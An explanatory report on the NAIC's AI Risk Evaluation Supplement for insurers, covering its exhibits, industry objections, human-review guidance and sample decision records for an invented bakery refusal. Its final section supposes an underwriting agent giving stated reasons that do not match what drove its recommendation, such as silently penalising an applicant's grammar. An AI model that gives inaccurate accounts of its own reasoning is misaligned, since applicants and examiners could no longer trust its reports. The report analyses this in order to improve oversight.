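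NAIC published version 5.0 of its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement on 31 August. Version 6.0 followed in October and drew more than 20 comment letters, according to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026). The working group then released version 7.0 and planned to present it for adoption at NAIC's national meeting, held in Dallas from 14 to 17 November (Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026)). Legal 500's article is dated 18 November but still describes the vote as upcoming, so adoption of version 7.0 remains unconfirmed.

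### What the four exhibits cover

NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* has four questionnaires, called exhibits. The table describes them as they stood in version 5.0.

| Exhibit | What the insurer provides | What the bakery's insurer might report |
|---|---|---|
| A | Counts of AI systems and models in each part of the business, and an inventory of models | Its underwriting agent, listed as generative or agentic AI |
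| B | Its written programme for governing AI, as a narrative or a checklist | Whether a person is in the loop, how it finds errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the agent |
| C | Details of each high-risk model | The agent's version, developer, limitations and last test date |
| D | The types and sources of data behind the models | The address-matching data and the name of its supplier |

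An examiner would usually start with Exhibit A and could stop there if the insurer barely used AI. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a staff summary of the changes in version 5.0, explains that the inventory was previously only an implied request.

Version 7.0 adds questions that examiners can ask about whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who built it, which changes to a model would trigger a new review, and how an insurer learns about changes or incidents at a vendor.

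It also limits Exhibit D to data used in high-risk models. The insurer sets the criteria for "high-risk" in version 5.0, although regulators can ask how it did so. If an insurer classified the flood lookup as a low-risk data service, the lookup would fall outside Exhibits C and D, even though it caused the bakery's refusal. An examiner would have to find it some other way, perhaps by asking what the agent relies on.

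### The dispute over systems that don't decide

On 7 December 2025, regulators and industry groups spent half a day editing the questionnaire. They worked mainly on its scope and Exhibit A, and ran out of time before reaching the other exhibits (NAIC, 2025).

According to the minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025), Karin Gyger of the American Council of Life Insurers suggested leaving out algorithms that don't make autonomous decisions. Amanda Theisen of Iowa replied that these systems might not make decisions but do influence them. Mary Block of Vermont agreed, and the regulators rejected the change.

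Under Gyger's proposal, the assisted insurer would have had nothing to report about its agent, because an underwriter spent two minutes approving the decision to refuse the bakery. The autonomous insurer would have had to answer questions about the same mistake by the same software.

The life insurers had a reasonable concern about the amount of work. *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (Gyger, Leifer and Bayerle, 2025), a letter sent five days earlier, called for a "targeted, streamlined, outcome-focused framework". Large insurers have many tools that only inform people, and describing every one would protect few applicants. But exempting assisted systems would have given insurers a reason to add a nominal reviewer, and the lending experiments suggest that even attentive reviewers leave many errors uncorrected. A threshold based on how much harm a tool could do would address the insurers' concern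 without creating that incentive.

Lindsey Stephani of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies asked the regulators to define "support", "augment" and "automate". They defined the terms in an early 2026 draft, and version 5.0 keeps those definitions. Support and augmentation mean much the same as they did in NAIC's earlier surveys, but automation now means that the system "does not involve human intervention".

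The surveys used the phrase "no human intervention on execution", which some insurers seem to have interpreted differently. Dropping "on execution" removes one ambiguity, but the new wording doesn't specify what a person has to do. A senior underwriter who approves 200 cases with one click has intervened in some sense, so her employer could call the system augmentation.

Whether an insurer says its agent augments decisions or automates them has limited effect, because Exhibit A treats both kinds of model as having the same direct impact on consumers. The insurer gains more by describing the agent as support. To do so, it could delete the word "decline" from the agent's output and leave "flood score 9, limit 7", which any underwriter would still read as a refusal.

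### Rules that anyone can read

Insurers also disagreed with regulators about generalized linear models, which many insurers use to set prices. Once built, such a model is usually a fixed formula, so an examiner can enter the same driver's details twice, get the same price, and see how much each detail affected it.

Version 5.0 counted these models as machine learning and warned that they can still discriminate unfairly. Version 6.0 let examiners exclude them from Exhibits B to D. In version 7.0, examiners can leave them out of the Supplement altogether, along with rule-based systems and other fixed formulas. Legal 500 traces this change to an industry suggestion that the test should be whether a model is static and transparent, whatever its label. The justification is that regulators already see these models in rate filings, where insurers explain how they calculate prices.

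That argument works well for pricing formulas but less well for refusals. A rate filing covers what the bakery would pay if accepted, but may not cover the insurer's rules for refusing it. The rule "Refuse any shop with a flood score of 7 or more" is static and transparent, but it still produced wrong refusals because the score belonged to another building. The travel insurer's website that sells policies after five health questions would also count as static and transparent, although it is fully autonomous.

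Examiners have discretion over the exclusion, and version 7.0 treats model type as only one factor in deciding whether to look further. Insurers asked for a firmer rule, and the table summarises this and several other requests.

| What insurers asked for | How regulators responded |
|---|---|
| Leave out systems that don't decide autonomously | Refused, because those systems influence decisions |
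| Leave out financial risk and cover only harm to consumers | Refused, because the two are hard to separate |
| Exclude static, transparent models automatically | Examiners may exclude them but don't have to |
| Drop Exhibit D | Kept it, but only for high-risk models |
| Count an effect on a consumer as adverse only if it breaks the law | Refused in version 7.0, so a lawful premium increase might count |
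| Drop the question about testing for proxies, meaning data that stand in for something like race | Agreed |
| Drop questions about unapproved AI and office assistants | Refused |

The concession on proxies is probably the most worrying one for applicants. A model that never sees an owner's race could still use her postcode to much the same effect, and examiners now have to think to ask about this themselves. The subject hasn't disappeared, since Exhibit C in version 5.0 included unfair discrimination among the things an insurer might test for.

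### Three questions about the human reviewer

Version 7.0 adds guidance on human review, especially for agentic AI. Legal 500 summarises what examiners should consider:

- whether the reviewer can actually overturn a decision, change it or pass it to someone more senior, and whether the insurer has records of this happening;
- whether she has the experience and qualifications to evaluate the AI tool's performance;
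- whether the design of the review supports effective oversight, and whether measures such as override and escalation rates show that it works.

At the assisted insurer, the bakery's underwriter had the authority to accept the bakery, change the terms or send the file to a senior colleague. To satisfy an examiner, the insurer should produce some files in which she or her colleagues did one of these things. If nobody has overridden the agent in a year, either the agent is excellent or she has no real authority.

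To be competent, an underwriter needs to understand the tool as well as the risk. She may know how bakeries catch fire without knowing that the flood lookup often confuses East and West Main Street. An insurer could meet this standard by telling its underwriters which mistakes the agent makes most often and then testing whether they spot them.

The third question is the hardest to answer with the measures that version 7.0 suggests. An override rate doesn't distinguish overrides that correct errors from those that introduce them. An escalation rate isn't much better, since an underwriter who is unsure of everything will escalate many cases. Blind rechecks of approved files would be stronger evidence.

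Many insurers may not have much evidence of either kind. In August 2026 Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC's working group that when he asks about governance, the most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. Insurers mostly answer in conversation, and he hasn't seen much documentation. He thinks an insurer should be able to show a case in which a person challenged the result, changed it or stopped the process.

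Even one such case would be more informative than a policy document, but insurers would pick their best example. An examiner could avoid this by choosing 20 files at random and asking the insurer to reconstruct each one.

The Supplement doesn't specify how much of this checking an examiner should do. Its questions come with requests for supporting documents, so examiners don't have to rely on managers' word alone. But it leaves the standard of proof to NAIC's existing handbooks, and the working group declined to adopt the formal evidence frameworks that several commenters proposed. Two examiners could therefore accept different evidence from the same insurer.

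### How state bank supervisors approach it

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors' framework of September 2026 covers banks and non-bank lenders and gives examiners more detailed instructions than the Supplement does. Legal 500 describes it as a step-by-step guide with opening questions, lists of documents to request, and sample uses of AI with a risk profile for each.

It also comes with a guide that helps examiners judge for themselves which uses are high-risk. The Supplement relies more on the insurer's own classification. If a lender classified a loan-approval agent as low-risk, an examiner could check that against the bank supervisors' guide.

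The bank supervisors wrote separate guidance for agentic AI, whereas version 7.0 of the Supplement dropped a standalone agentic question from Exhibit C. Insurance examiners can still ask about agents elsewhere, but the new guidance most relevant to agents is about the human reviewer, and there is no reviewer when an agent approves a loan by itself.

Imsirovic says in his presentation that, for a system that acts, he would look for tests of its permissions, a log detailed enough to reconstruct what it did, a way to stop it and return to a safe state, and a person with authority to override it. For a lender, returning to a safe state might mean holding loans that the agent has approved but not yet funded. Imsirovic puts autonomous underwriting decisions in the group that needs the strictest controls.

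Permissions deserve particular attention because agents are getting more of them. Imsirovic cited work by the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England on more than 177,000 agent tools. The share of usage involving tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter to 65% over 16 months. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. Few of these are likely to belong to insurers, because most insurers' agents are still in early pilots, according to Imsirovic. But an agent's permissions may still have changed a lot since an examiner checked them last year.

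States have their own expectations too. Connecticut's banking department issued guidance in September and plans to review how the firms it regulates govern AI, including senior managers' involvement. Michigan expects a financial firm's decisions to be "not inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory", a standard the bakery's refusal would fail because it was inaccurate.

### Two decision records

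An examiner who picks the bakery's file needs a record made at the time of the decision. The two invented records below document the same refusal, one from the assisted insurer and one from the autonomous insurer. The last column shows which of the four kinds of accountability each field helps with: explaining the decision, legal liability to the applicant, responsibility to the regulator, and who bears the loss under a contract.

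| Field | Assisted insurer | Autonomous insurer | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Application for 410 East Main Street; flood score of 9 from the record for 410 West Main Street; match confidence 72% | The same | Explanation: which fact was wrong. Contract: who supplied it |
| Versions | Dated versions of the model, prompt, underwriting manual and flood data; agent has read-only tools | The same, but the agent also has a tool for sending refusals | Explanation: whether anyone can rerun the case. Regulator: whether the insurer tested this version |
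| Rule or limit | Refuse shops scoring 7 or more; refer address matches below 60% | The same | Regulator: whether the rules were reasonable |
| Recommendation | Decline, 9 March, 10:02 | Decline, 9 March, 10:02 | Explanation: what the system contributed |
| Person or authority behind the outcome | Named underwriter, authorised to refuse any shop, 10:41; file open for two minutes; flood record not opened | No person on this case; the risk committee approved automatic refusals on 3 November, with a threshold set by the operations manager | Regulator: who had the authority. Applicant: whether a person really decided |
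| Reasons | Agent: "High flood risk." Underwriter: "Agree, flood." | Agent: "High flood risk." | Applicant: whether the stated reason was lawful and true |
| Later correction | 20 March: broker reports the wrong address; score corrected to 2; underwriter offers cover at $6,000 | The same, and a log search finds six more refusals based on doubtful matches | Applicant: what remedy she got. Contract: what the error cost |

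The authority field is the easiest one to fill in badly. An insurer with autonomous underwriting might write "system", which doesn't identify who allowed the system to refuse shops. An insurer with assisted underwriting might record only the underwriter's name and the time of her click. It is much more useful to record that she had the file open for two minutes and never opened the flood record, although a file can sit open on a screen while she answers the phone. If she had 200 files to read that day, the record should include that number too, or she will look more careless than she was.

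The versions field needs more than the model's name. Imsirovic pointed out that a modern AI system may also include a prompt, retrieved information, memory, tools and permissions. He mentioned tests in which models did 59% better at simulated cyberattacks, without retraining, after the testers raised the models' computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). An insurer could similarly change its agent's behaviour without changing the model, and a record that listed only the model would not show the change.

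A good record also creates some risk for the insurer, because an applicant's lawyer could use it as evidence. But an insurer that recorded less to avoid this risk would struggle to prove that the flood supplier caused the error, or that a refused applicant was wrong about the reason for the refusal.

The bakery's owner won't learn much from this directly, because the Supplement tells regulators to keep insurers' answers confidential under state law. She benefits later if an examiner finds the pattern and the insurer reopens her case.

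### Why the agent's reasons may not be the cause

Both records list "high flood risk" as the agent's stated reason. That may be true, but its appearance in the record doesn't prove it.

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, each of which depends on all the text before it, including the prompt, the application, the manual and its own earlier output. It produces its explanation the same way. Training tends to reward explanations that people find convincing, and nothing in the process checks whether they match what determined the recommendation.

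If the agent writes "decline" before it writes its reasons, those written reasons cannot have caused the recommendation. Asking it to reason before it answers helps, because the answer can then depend on the reasoning. But something the agent never mentions could still influence both. For example, grammatical mistakes in the owner's email might make the agent judge her whole application more harshly. It might then give the flood score more weight in its reasoning and recommend declining the application, without mentioning her English.

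Rerunning the case with one fact changed would help expose this. If the agent still refused the bakery in most runs with a flood score of 2, the insurer should correct the grammar in the email and rerun the case.

The problem largely goes away if ordinary code applies the rule, which is another reason to use code for numerical rules. When a program logs "flood score 9, limit 7, decline", the logged comparison caused the refusal. With a score of 6, the program would have continued. If the score was for the wrong building, the log won't show that, but it will show a reader which number to check.

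Human underwriters can also be wrong about their own reasons. An underwriter who wrote "Agree, flood" may have weighed the flood risk, or may have agreed because she was in a hurry. An examiner can question her but can't have her reread the bakery's file as if for the first time. The insurer can have an agent do that as many times as it likes, so the agent's reasons are in one respect easier to test than hers.

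That advantage lasts only as long as the insurer can run the same system. Vendors retire old models, and flood records change. An insurer that waits until an examiner visits two years later may have a complete record of the bakery's case but no way to rerun it. It would do better to rerun a sample of refusals each month, while the same version is still in use, and store the results with the original records.
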